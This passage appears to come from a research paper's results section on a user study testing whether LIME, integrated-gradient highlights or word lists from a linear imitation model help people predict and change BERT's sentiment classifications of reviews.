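The linear imitation was a bag-of-words classifier trained on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 additional reviews, and it matched 88.2% of them. Each word list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for one class. Only the group with these lists did significantly better (at the 5% level) than the group without explanations. None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses about the predictions.

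Participants paid attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions replaced a word in the top 20% of highlighted words. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation. This suggests that LIME's highlights were less faithful here, although the result also depended on the replacements people chose.

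The word lists' success is encouraging for class rankings. People saw the same 40 words throughout the practice phase, which probably made them easier to remember than highlights that changed with every review. A list built from LIME scores over many reviews would have given LIME the same advantage. The lists described the linear model that imitated BERT, so some of their words may have correlated with BERT's predictions without influencing them. Still, BERT's lower confidence on the edited reviews shows that people had learned something about BERT itself, which asking them whether the lists were helpful could not have shown.
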